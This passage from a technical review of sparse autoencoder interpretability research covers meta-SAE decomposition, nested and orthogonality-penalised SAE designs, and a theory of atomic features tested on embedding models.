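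$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i, \qquad \text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-a(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(g(S))}$$

This residual is zero if the effects add up perfectly, but it can also be small when the latents interact substantially. For example, if two latents each raise the score from 0 to 1 when kept alone, and keeping both raises it to 3, the residual is only about 5%, even though the joint effect is 50% larger than the 2 expected from adding the separate effects.

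The main experiments covered three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Ma and colleagues measured 384 subsets per prompt, fitted the formula on 256 and tested it on the other 128. The median residual ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding a term for every pair of latents improved the predicted ranking of the unseen subsets in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

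A low residual alone is weak evidence that the latents are the right units. If the later layers were linear over the tested activations, any way of dividing the same activity into pieces would give a residual of zero. The researchers therefore also randomly rotated the contributions of the 16 latents into 16 other pieces with the same total. The latents had the lower residual in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral, the residual for subject-verb agreement was 2.2% with the latents and 12.0% with the rotated pieces, but for comparing numbers it was 6.5% and 6.6%. Overall, latents seem to suit the model better than an arbitrary division of the same activity.

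Adding directions to a model gave much less orderly results. Ma and colleagues steered Llama with combinations of 16 published SAE directions, each at a different layer, and recorded its accuracy on 1,400 difficult exam questions. The additive formula left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pair terms reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78 overall, but fell in four of the 14 subjects. Steering may add directions to activations where they would not normally occur, so it is a harsher test than removing latents that are already active.

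These experiments combine whole latents, not the pieces of a single one, but the same design would work for meta-latents. The Einstein latent's six parts and the remainder have only 128 subsets, so all of them could be measured. If the parts gave a clearly lower residual than rotated versions with the same total, this would be evidence that GPT-2 responds to "German" and "science" as separate things within Einstein. If they did no better, the decomposition might describe the latent's direction well without describing how the model uses it.

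### A dictionary with known atoms

Training the same meta-SAE on three synthetic dictionaries, each with 49,152 directions in 768 dimensions, could show what a meta-SAE detects. The first dictionary would contain unrelated directions. The second would contain families of similar directions, with no direction built from others. In the third, each direction would be the sum of a few entries from a known list, plus a remainder of its own. The results would show whether the meta-SAE can distinguish directions built from shared parts from those that are only similar, and whether it recovers the known parts.

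Suppose a dictionary has 2,304 families of about 21 directions each, with a cosine of 0.5 between members of the same family. This is at the top of the 0.43 to 0.50 range for the Einstein latent and its nearest neighbours. A meta-SAE with one entry per family would explain about 52% of the variance, almost the same as the 55% for GPT-2. The variance explained therefore can't show whether a dictionary consists of compounds or of families of similar directions.

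The strengths of the meta-latents might help show whether a latent is basic. In the family dictionary, each direction would have one dominant meta-latent with a strength of about 0.72. The Einstein latent has six meta-latents, none stronger than 0.31, which looks more like a mixture of several overlapping families. The control would show how reliable this interpretation is, and it could include circles like the one for the days of the week.

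Neither the 2024 post nor the ICLR 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues reports such a control. Chanin used the approach in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, where synthetic SAEs with a known ground truth were among the checks used to audit the quality measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Two of the measures failed several of the checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs.

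## Can a dictionary be trained so that its latents resist decomposition?

Several groups have changed how SAEs are trained so that fewer latents share parts. Some change what the latents have to reconstruct, and others add a penalty on the decoder directions.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), describes one for Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. Its first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally the whole set. Training minimises the sum of the five errors, plus a small term to revive inactive latents:

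$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big( \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i \Big) \Big\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of five sizes. The first 2,048 latents affect all five errors, and the last 34,816 affect only the fifth. Each latent has the same value in every reconstruction that includes it, so it can't be active in a small dictionary and inactive in a larger one.

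This protects general latents from absorption. Suppose that the model represents a comma as the sum of a "punctuation" direction and a "comma" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. The inner dictionary has only a punctuation latent, and the outer one adds a comma latent. The punctuation latent can stay active on commas, or the comma latent can absorb its direction:

| On a comma | Punctuation latent stays active | Comma latent absorbs it |
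|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error, outer dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, inner dictionary | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE has only the outer dictionary, so absorption frees a latent without adding error. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption adds 1 to the error on every comma. The nested loss therefore discourages absorption but doesn't rule it out, because the freed latent could still remove more error elsewhere than absorption adds.

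The same reasoning applies to the nine coloured shapes if the inner dictionary has only six latents. Three colour latents and three shape latents can rebuild all nine inputs, while six compound latents would leave three inputs without a match.

On Gemma, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The ordinary SAE also spread information about a word's first letter over three latents on average, while the Matryoshka SAE used one.

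### Meta-SAEs as a benchmark

When the punctuation latent stays active, the comma latent only needs to represent what is specific to commas. The directions for commas, full stops and question marks then no longer each include "punctuation", so a meta-SAE should find less shared structure among them. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested this on a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and on ordinary BatchTopK SAEs matched to each of its nested dictionaries in size and sparsity. They trained a meta-SAE on each dictionary's decoder directions, with a quarter as many entries as the dictionary and an average of four active.

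For the largest dictionaries, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the BatchTopK directions and 42% of the Matryoshka ones. As dictionaries grew from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, the share explained rose for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for the Matryoshka SAE.

These dictionaries come from layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, according to an earlier blog post by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, which describes dictionaries of the same sizes and sparsity. The absorption figures above come from a different dictionary, at layer 12.

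The 42% should be compared with a baseline of 25%, because a meta-SAE with a quarter as many entries as the dictionary could explain that much of the variance of unrelated directions by memorising one in four. The BatchTopK result (55%) is 30 points above the baseline and the Matryoshka result (42%) is 17 points above it, so nested training removes a little over 40% of the sharing that memorisation can't explain. The BatchTopK result is also weaker evidence of sharing than the 55% for GPT-2, where the meta-SAE had only 5% as many entries as the dictionary and so could memorise less.

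The nested loss contains no term for the similarity of decoder directions, so the meta-SAE is an independent test here. Adding a random direction to each latent would lower the score without removing any shared parts. But lowering it from 55% to 42% this way would take random components with about 24% of each direction's squared length, and the dictionary would lose roughly a quarter of the variance it explains. The actual loss on the layer-12 dictionaries was far smaller. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the activation variance and the BatchTopK SAE 72%.

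### What nesting costs

Besides explaining two points less variance, a Matryoshka SAE with five nested dictionaries takes about 50% longer to train. The language model's predictions degrade less than the reconstruction does. When an SAE's output replaces the original activations, the model predicts about as well with the Matryoshka SAE as with the others at larger L0s.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues also tried variations that show a trade-off between prediction loss and absorption. When they weighted each error by the number of latents its dictionary adds, which emphasizes the full dictionary more, prediction loss matched BatchTopK's but absorption increased. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made prediction loss and the interpretability of the latents much worse.

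A more basic objection, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) make in *OrtSAE*, is that the inner dictionaries merge correlated features. The smallest has to reconstruct activations with 2,048 latents, which is in the range where Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging. A Matryoshka SAE's "punctuation" latent may therefore stay active on every comma but have a direction that mixes in something else.

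Nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every training run either, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B in seven cycles. After each cycle, they selected the general latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated effect on the model's next-token loss, and fixed those latents' encoder weights for the next cycle. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two cycles. That number depends on the 90% cut-off, so it isn't a count of the model's general features.

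### Storing the hierarchy in the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but doesn't record which specific latent belongs to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each specific latent a parent and lets it activate only when the parent does. Training also uses a nested loss and moves latents that have stopped activating to parents that need more children.

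Earlier work mostly identified parents by checking whether one latent is active whenever another is. Cao and colleagues found this unreliable. One latent, active mainly on time expressions such as "weekdays" and "morning", appeared to have a child that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words too. They therefore also train a simple classifier to detect the inputs that activate the child, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five that align best with the classifier's direction.

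In GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs with 24,576 latents produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or ordinary TopK SAEs. But their latents were slightly more similar to one another than a Matryoshka SAE's, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that many Tree SAE latents never activate. The design also implies that a dictionary can handle compounds by including their breakdown instead of making them indivisible. For example, a Tree SAE can store "punctuation" as the parent of "comma".

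### Pushing similar directions apart

Korznikov and colleagues act on the decoder directions directly. Their method, OrtSAE, finds each latent's most similar neighbour and penalises the square of the cosine between them, averaged over the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( \max_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \Big)^2$$

With 65,536 latents, comparing every pair would mean computing about two billion cosine similarities at each training step. The method instead divides the latents at random into eight groups and searches for neighbours only within each group, which cuts the number of comparisons to an eighth. The groups change at every step, so any two similar latents will eventually be compared.

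On Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was close to the value for random directions, 2.7 times lower than in a BatchTopK SAE and 1.5 times lower than in a Matryoshka SAE. But composition, measured with a meta-SAE, was only 15% lower than in ordinary SAEs.

The geometry suggests why. Suppose a latent and many others are each an equal blend of four orthogonal parts, and the latent shares one part with each of the others. Its cosine with each is 0.25, which adds 0.06 to the penalty, whereas a near-duplicate at 0.9 adds 0.81. A penalty on pairs therefore does little to discourage a latent that overlaps slightly with many others, even though a meta-SAE can rebuild it exactly from its four parts.

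### Training against a meta-SAE

Levinson penalises that kind of sharing instead, by training the meta-SAE together with the main SAE. Let $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ be the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The main SAE's loss gains a term that is large when the reconstruction is good:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

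The weight $\lambda_2$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma^2$ sets how good a reconstruction has to be before the penalty becomes large. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and directions of length 1, the penalty is 1 for a latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly, 0.64 for one with 55% of its variance explained, and 0.37 for one it can't reconstruct at all.

Training alternates between the two networks. The main SAE trains on activations for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays frozen, acting as what Levinson calls a critic. During these steps, each of the main SAE's decoder directions moves away from the meta-SAE's current reconstruction of it. The main SAE must still reconstruct activations, which limits how far the directions move. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps to reconstruct the new decoder directions.

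Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE, 1,800 in the meta-SAE and 100 million tokens of web text. The comparison was an identical SAE trained alone. One measure was how often latents are active together, beyond what chance would produce. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the shares of tokens on which two latents are active, and $q_{ij}$ is the share on which both are, then

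$$\varphi = \frac{q_{ij} - q_i q_j}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)\,q_j(1-q_j)}}$$

For two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens and together on 0.1%, $\varphi$ is 0.09. Levinson averaged its size over all 209 million pairs of latents. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the results at the three penalty strengths were:

| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
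| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

The middle row was the best of the nine settings tried. At a weight of 1.0, co-occurrence rose at every value of $\sigma^2$. Levinson attributes this to an overly strong penalty, which forces directions apart even when the data give them a common structure.

The 7.5% reduction in average $\varphi$ probably overstates the effect. The SAE trained alone had an average $\varphi$ of 0.00227, and the joint one had about 0.00210. But four other SAEs that Levinson trained alone averaged 0.00215, with differences of only about 0.00001 between them. Levinson cites these four runs to show that chance can't explain the gain, but they also suggest that the baseline was unusually high. The reduction is about 2% when measured against their average.

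The other measure was a fuzzing test. One language model describes a latent, and a judge model uses the description to tell a real example of the latent's activity from one whose most active words have been swapped for random ones. Scores run from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. The average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, a 7.6% increase. Levinson paired each joint latent with its closest counterpart in the ordinary SAE, and the joint one scored higher in 51.6% of the pairs. With more than 20,000 pairs, that is too far from half to be chance, but any one joint latent is only slightly more likely than not to score higher than its counterpart.

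### "Too" and "let"

In Levinson's examples, the ordinary SAE has one latent for "too", which is active on both "it was too hot" and "me too", while the joint SAE has a separate latent for each sense. Similarly, the ordinary SAE has one latent for "let" and the joint SAE has three.

| Latent | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: "too" | 0.727 |
| Joint: "too" meaning excess, in contexts of regret or a bad outcome | 0.681 |
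| Joint: "too" meaning "also", at the end of a sentence | 0.174 |
| Ordinary: "let" | 0.641 |
| Joint: "let" as a suggestion ("Let's go") | 0.646 |
| Joint: "let" as a change of topic ("Let me now turn to") | 0.273 |
| Joint: "let" as permission | 0.497 |

Both new latents score lower than the one they replace, even though separating the two senses of "too" seems like an improvement, since they have little in common. The description of the ordinary latent mentions only excess and still scored 0.727, so the test didn't detect the blend of senses that the method was supposed to remove.

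The split of "let" resembles that of "talk" in GPT-2 Small, where a meta-SAE broke most of the finer latents down into "talking" plus a modifier. The three "let" latents might break down in the same way. Training a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary would show whether they do.

Levinson also applied the method to Gemma 2 9B and describes the results as only directional. The SAEs weren't fully trained, and the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. Fuzzing scores for about 1,000 latents rose by 8.6% at the setting that had worked best on GPT-2 Large, the only one of the six settings with a clear gain. The most convincing example from Gemma is a latent for "cookies" that covered both baking and web browsers. The joint SAE has one latent for the baking meaning and two for the browser meaning.

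### Is low decomposability a sound target?

The neurons of a layer are at right angles to one another by construction, so by the limit derived earlier, a meta-SAE with 5% as many entries as there are neurons could explain at most about 5% of their directions. Neurons would therefore look far more atomic than the latents of any of these dictionaries. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so resistance to decomposition isn't enough to make a unit basic.

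It may not be necessary either, because a model's own features can be related. Suppose that the model represents two features in directions 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), and that a penalty has forced their latents to 90 degrees apart. If the latents move by equal amounts, each ends up 15 degrees away from its feature. When the first feature occurs alone with strength 1, its own latent reconstructs it best with a value of 0.97, which leaves a squared error of 0.07. The second latent can remove that error with a value of 0.26, but then it is active on an input that doesn't contain its feature. The two latents have to be active together more often as the penalty pushes their directions further apart. This may be why co-occurrence rose at Levinson's strongest setting.

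Other designs therefore penalise only some kinds of overlap. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies an orthogonality penalty only to the most general latents, because earlier work found that features that can be changed independently are orthogonal in a certain sense. The SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) chooses its active latents one at a time, each to explain what remains after subtracting the contributions of the earlier ones. General latents and their refinements end up nearly orthogonal, but alternatives at the same level, such as the days of the week, can stay similar.

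In Cao and colleagues' comparison, this sequential SAE had the best reconstruction, but it had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE and its latents were more similar to one another. Absorption is a defect, but the similarity is a defect only if similar latents are redundant, and the design is based on the view that some of them aren't. Several of these studies measure composition by average similarity to the nearest neighbour, which can't show whether similar latents are redundant.

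A measure is also less informative once training has optimised it. The dissimilarity of OrtSAE's latents shows only that its penalty works, while the fall in absorption is independent evidence. In Levinson's method, the meta-SAE may fail to rebuild a direction because the direction has lost its shared parts, or only because it has moved away from what the meta-SAE's 1,800 entries can express. The higher reconstruction error fits both explanations. Levinson avoids this problem by using co-occurrence and fuzzing, although co-occurrence was also the criterion for choosing the best setting.

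A better test would use features that researchers know in advance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues ran two such tests. The first used artificial activations built from a tree of 20 features, where each specific feature occurs only when its parent does. An ordinary SAE absorbed the general features, while a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents recovered nearly all the true directions. But the data had exactly the nested structure that the method assumes.

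The second test used networks trained only on board games, where the position of every piece is known. The researchers checked how well each SAE's latents matched features of the board and whether the board could be reconstructed from them. On both measures the Matryoshka SAE was about as good as four other designs, but it was slightly worse at an L0 above 150. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues suggest that it did worse there because the chess network is small, with activations of only 512 numbers, and they base their conclusions on Gemma instead.

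## Could a large enough dictionary still recover atoms?

Matryoshka and Tree SAEs build a hierarchy into training because ordinary SAEs tend to lose their general latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that ordinary SAEs can recover general and specific features together without this hierarchy, if the dictionary is large enough and enough latents can be active at once. Their paper makes the strongest case that basic units exist and that SAEs can find them.

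### The postulate and the uniqueness theorem

The theory has one postulate, a precise version of the common view that networks represent features as directions and add them together. There is a fixed list of $M$ directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ of length 1, the atoms, whose weighted sum gives the activation $\mathbf{x}$ exactly on every input:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

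The strengths $z_i$ are zero or positive, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any one input. $M$ can be far larger than the number of dimensions.

The directions also have to be well-behaved. For some constant $\gamma$ above zero, and for every vector $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\|\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

Under this condition, only one sparse combination of atoms can produce a given activation. If two combinations produced the same one, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $\mathbf{A}$ would map it to zero, which the condition rules out. Peng and colleagues impose the same condition on every rival dictionary.

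A dictionary with quite different directions might still reconstruct the same activations, so the uniqueness theorem adds a condition called richness. For any $K$ atoms, the inputs that use only those atoms must not all fit within a finite set of lower-dimensional slices. This means every combination of $K$ atoms has to occur, and their strengths can't be tied to one another.

Suppose that these conditions hold and that a rival dictionary with $m$ entries, at most $k$ of them active at once, also rebuilds every activation exactly. Then:

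- The rival can't use fewer active entries than the atoms do, so $k \ge K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival is the atomic dictionary with its entries in another order.
- If the rival is shorter ($m < M$), it needs at least twice as many active entries on some input ($k \ge 2K$).

Peng and colleagues also publish versions of their proofs for Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments, so the doubts are mostly about the assumptions.

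### Coloured shapes under the theorem

The dictionary of nine coloured shapes looks like a counterexample, since it rebuilds each input with one active latent instead of two.

But the equal strengths of colour and shape violate the richness condition, because they put every blue square on a single line, a lower-dimensional slice of the plane that "blue" and "square" span. If the two strengths varied independently, blue squares would fill part of that plane, and a dictionary limited to one active latent would need a separate latent for every ratio of blue to square.

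If the strengths are independent, the six original directions can be recovered. A rival dictionary with six entries, two active at a time, has to cover the blue-square plane with one pair of entries and the blue-circle plane with another. Because its directions are well-behaved and the planes meet in a line, the two pairs must share an entry. That entry lies in both planes, so it must be "blue", the line where they meet. The same reasoning applies to the other colours and the shapes.

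Richness also fails when some combinations never occur. Strictly, it already fails in the grid, because no input is both blue and red, but this doesn't affect the argument, which uses only pairs of a colour and a shape. If blue things were always squares, however, there would be no second plane to locate "blue". A rival dictionary could tilt its "blue" entry away from "square", compensate with a higher value for "square", and rebuild every activation just as well. No amount of data on the model's activations would show which dictionary was right.

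Compounds are therefore clearly better than atoms only when the atoms' strengths vary exactly together, and atoms are ambiguous when some combinations are missing. Real features could come close to either condition without meeting it exactly, and that may be enough for an SAE because it tolerates some error.

The theorem also measures sparsity differently from an SAE's training loss. $K$ is the largest number of active entries on any input, while an L1 penalty or an average L0 favors sparser codes for common inputs. Adding one "blue square" latent to the six separate ones lowers the average number of active latents but leaves the maximum at two. Ordinary SAE training allows this dictionary, but the theorem's assumptions exclude it. Its directions aren't well-behaved, because "blue" plus "square" minus $\sqrt{2}$ times "blue square" is zero.

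### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has atoms, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues deal with this in a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. Take a dictionary of size $m$ that allows $K$ active latents and whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It recovers every atom for which

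$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered when some latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the dictionary size or the number of atoms. The theorem also requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, and that the atoms' strengths vary smoothly within a range.

The proof begins with a dictionary that keeps the $m$ most common atoms and drops the rest. Its average error is at most $K\,T(m)$, so the trained dictionary's error can't be much larger. An atom that is far more common than the dropped ones appears in so many inputs that the trained dictionary must reconstruct most of the combinations containing it almost perfectly. Each of those combinations has a matching group of latents, and the one latent that all the groups share corresponds to the atom.

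This predicts that as a dictionary grows, it recovers atoms from most to least common and keeps the ones it has found. The guarantee is weak, though. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom falls as $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. For $\alpha = 2$ that is the square root of $m$, or 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072, ignoring the constant factor.

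The constant $C$ makes the theorem's condition much harder to meet. The proof confines the argument to smaller and smaller regions, and the value of $C$ it supplies grows very quickly with $K$. With only eight active atoms and the most favourable values for everything else, a calculation from the proof's formulas puts $C$ above $10^{190}$. An atom would have to be at least that many times as common as all the missing atoms together. Taken literally, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a dictionary that lacks any atom found in its training data. Peng and colleagues say the bound is loose, and the case for useful recovery at realistic sizes rests on their simulations and experiments.

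In one simulation, they generated data from 4,096 known atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. When the SAEs also allowed eight active latents and the atoms' frequencies fell off at a moderate rate ($\alpha = 1.6$), 94% to 96% of the latents at each size had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern at every larger size. That share fell sharply when the SAEs allowed far too few active latents.

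### Parents and children

The recovery principle doesn't cover hierarchies, because a child feature such as "comma" never occurs without its parent, "punctuation". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that are active on the same inputs as each member of the family, but it doesn't guarantee their directions. For a parent $i$, a child $j$ and any number $\lambda$,

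$$z_i\,\mathbf{a}_i + z_j\,\mathbf{a}_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,\mathbf{a}_i + z_j\,(\mathbf{a}_j - \lambda\,\mathbf{a}_i)$$

so the child's direction can change as long as the parent's value changes to compensate.

With $\lambda = -1$ this identity describes absorption, because the parent's latent falls to $z_i - z_j$, which is zero when the two have equal strength. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, in which case the parent's latent would have to be negative. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case where the two are always equally strong, which is when absorption gives the sparsest code. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, so the assumption may often fail in practice, though overly strict limits on the number of active latents could also explain their result.

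### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They embedded about 90 million texts with each of two models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, and trained TopK SAEs on the vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, each twice the size of the one before, and the number of latents active for each text rose from 32 to 128.

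The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary persist in all the larger ones. Peng and colleagues compare the small dictionary with each larger one separately, pairing as many latents as possible. Each latent can be used only once, and two latents can be paired only if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent persistent if it is paired in every comparison.

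| Dictionary size | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a second Gemini run of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 therefore have a match at five larger sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. The last column compares runs that differ only in random seed. At 32,768 latents, almost half have no counterpart in the second run, so most failures to persist at that size may have nothing to do with dictionary size. The theory allows for this because its guarantees don't cover rare atoms. Even so, a large part of any one dictionary depends on chance.

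The threshold favors the theory, because an equal blend of two perpendicular atoms just passes it. If a small dictionary contains the blend and a larger one contains the two atoms, the blend still counts as persistent, although it has split. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by how closely their values correlate over the whole set of texts, which guards better against this mistake. With a threshold of 0.7 on that measure, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron ones persisted. These figures are well above zero but well below the 94% or more in the simulation, where the atoms were known to exist and the threshold was a stricter 0.8.

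More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. This gives only limited support to the principle, because SAEs train on more examples of common patterns and would probably learn them more consistently even if those patterns were not atoms.

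The second prediction was that dictionaries trained on different data share latents. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection and on four subsets, including one made only from datasets built on Wikipedia and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the dictionary trained on another subset. They compared this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%.

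Chance can't explain the SAE result, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. But PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because it isn't designed to find recurring subjects and two components with similar variance can rotate into each other when the data change slightly. Any method that finds recurring subjects might find many of the same ones in two collections, whether or not the model builds its embeddings from them.

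Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models with each other. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each model's largest dictionary (roughly 8%) had a counterpart in the other model with a correlation of 0.7 or more, including latents for trade tariffs and source-code comments.

### The parent that disappears and returns

The third prediction was that sufficiently large dictionaries contain both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested it with words grouped by their first one or two letters, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped by biological classification. For each category they looked for the single latent that best identified its members. On average, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the best recovery at every level of all three hierarchies.

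The letter "a" shows how this can happen. The table gives the share of words in each group that activated the best "words starting with a" latent. Each row uses the same latent throughout.

| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

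The general latent works at a dictionary size of 512. It has large gaps at 2,048, where "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, but works again at 131,072. Someone who compared only the first two dictionaries would conclude that larger dictionaries lose general latents.

However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because the largest dictionary also allows four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from limits on active latents that are too tight, which would mean that dictionary size matters less than the heading "scaling" suggests.

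Their schematic example shows why. A model represents a cat as "pet" plus "cat" and a dog as "pet" plus "dog". The three directions are at right angles, and every strength equals 1.

| Latents in the dictionary | What they represent | Squared error | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pet", with a little "cat" and "dog" | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | "Pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Pet", "cat" and "dog" | 0 | 2 |

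Going from two latents to three doubles the number of active latents without lowering the error. An SAE limited to one latent per input will therefore never learn the third latent, however large it is. Even with two latents allowed per input, the second and third dictionaries have the same error, and the third becomes better only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately.

### Which way does the decomposition run?

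Peng and colleagues call "pet + cat" a molecule. In their account, small dictionaries contain molecules and larger ones break them into atoms. Because nobody has a list of the true atoms, they use the latents of the 131,072-entry Gemini dictionary as stand-ins.

One latent in the 4,096-entry dictionary is active on texts about mathematical transforms and on "are autobots stronger than decepticons?", a question about the Transformers toys and films. A greedy search rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the large dictionary, with a cosine of 0.975. The five with the largest positive weights respond to the word "transform" (0.68), the Transformers franchise (0.20), the idea of change (0.17), electrical transformers (0.16) and geometric or matrix operations (0.06). The 17 latents explain 95% of the variance, while 17 directions chosen the same way from 131,072 random ones would explain only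 about a tenth by a rough estimate, but this is a single, hand-picked example.

The meta-SAE did the reverse. It broke latents of a large dictionary, such as the Einstein latent, into parts that resemble the latents of smaller dictionaries.

| | Meta-SAE | Molecular account |
|---|---|---|
| Latents broken down | All 49,152 in a large GPT-2 dictionary | Selected ones in small Gemini Embedding dictionaries |
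| Source of the parts | 2,304 shared meta-latents | 131,072 latents of a larger dictionary |
| Typical fit | About four parts, 55% of variance | 17 parts, 95% of variance, for "transform" |
| Where the simpler units should be | In a short list of broad directions | In a larger dictionary with enough active latents |

Both kinds of sum can be correct for the same vectors. Suppose the small dictionary has a latent for "pet" and the large one has "pet + cat" and "pet + dog". Adding the large dictionary's two latents gives mostly "pet", so the small dictionary's latent looks like a sum of them. But each of those two latents is also "pet" plus something more specific, so it looks like a sum that includes the small dictionary's latent. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which latent contains the other.

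The better fit of the molecular account doesn't settle the matter either, because that account uses more parts and chooses them from a far longer list. The meta-SAE shortens the description of a dictionary about 17-fold, whereas describing 4,096 latents with 131,072 parts doesn't shorten it at all. The evidence for the molecular account comes from activations instead. The question about autobots activates the franchise latent strongly and the other four barely or not at all, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary's latent had merged separate features.

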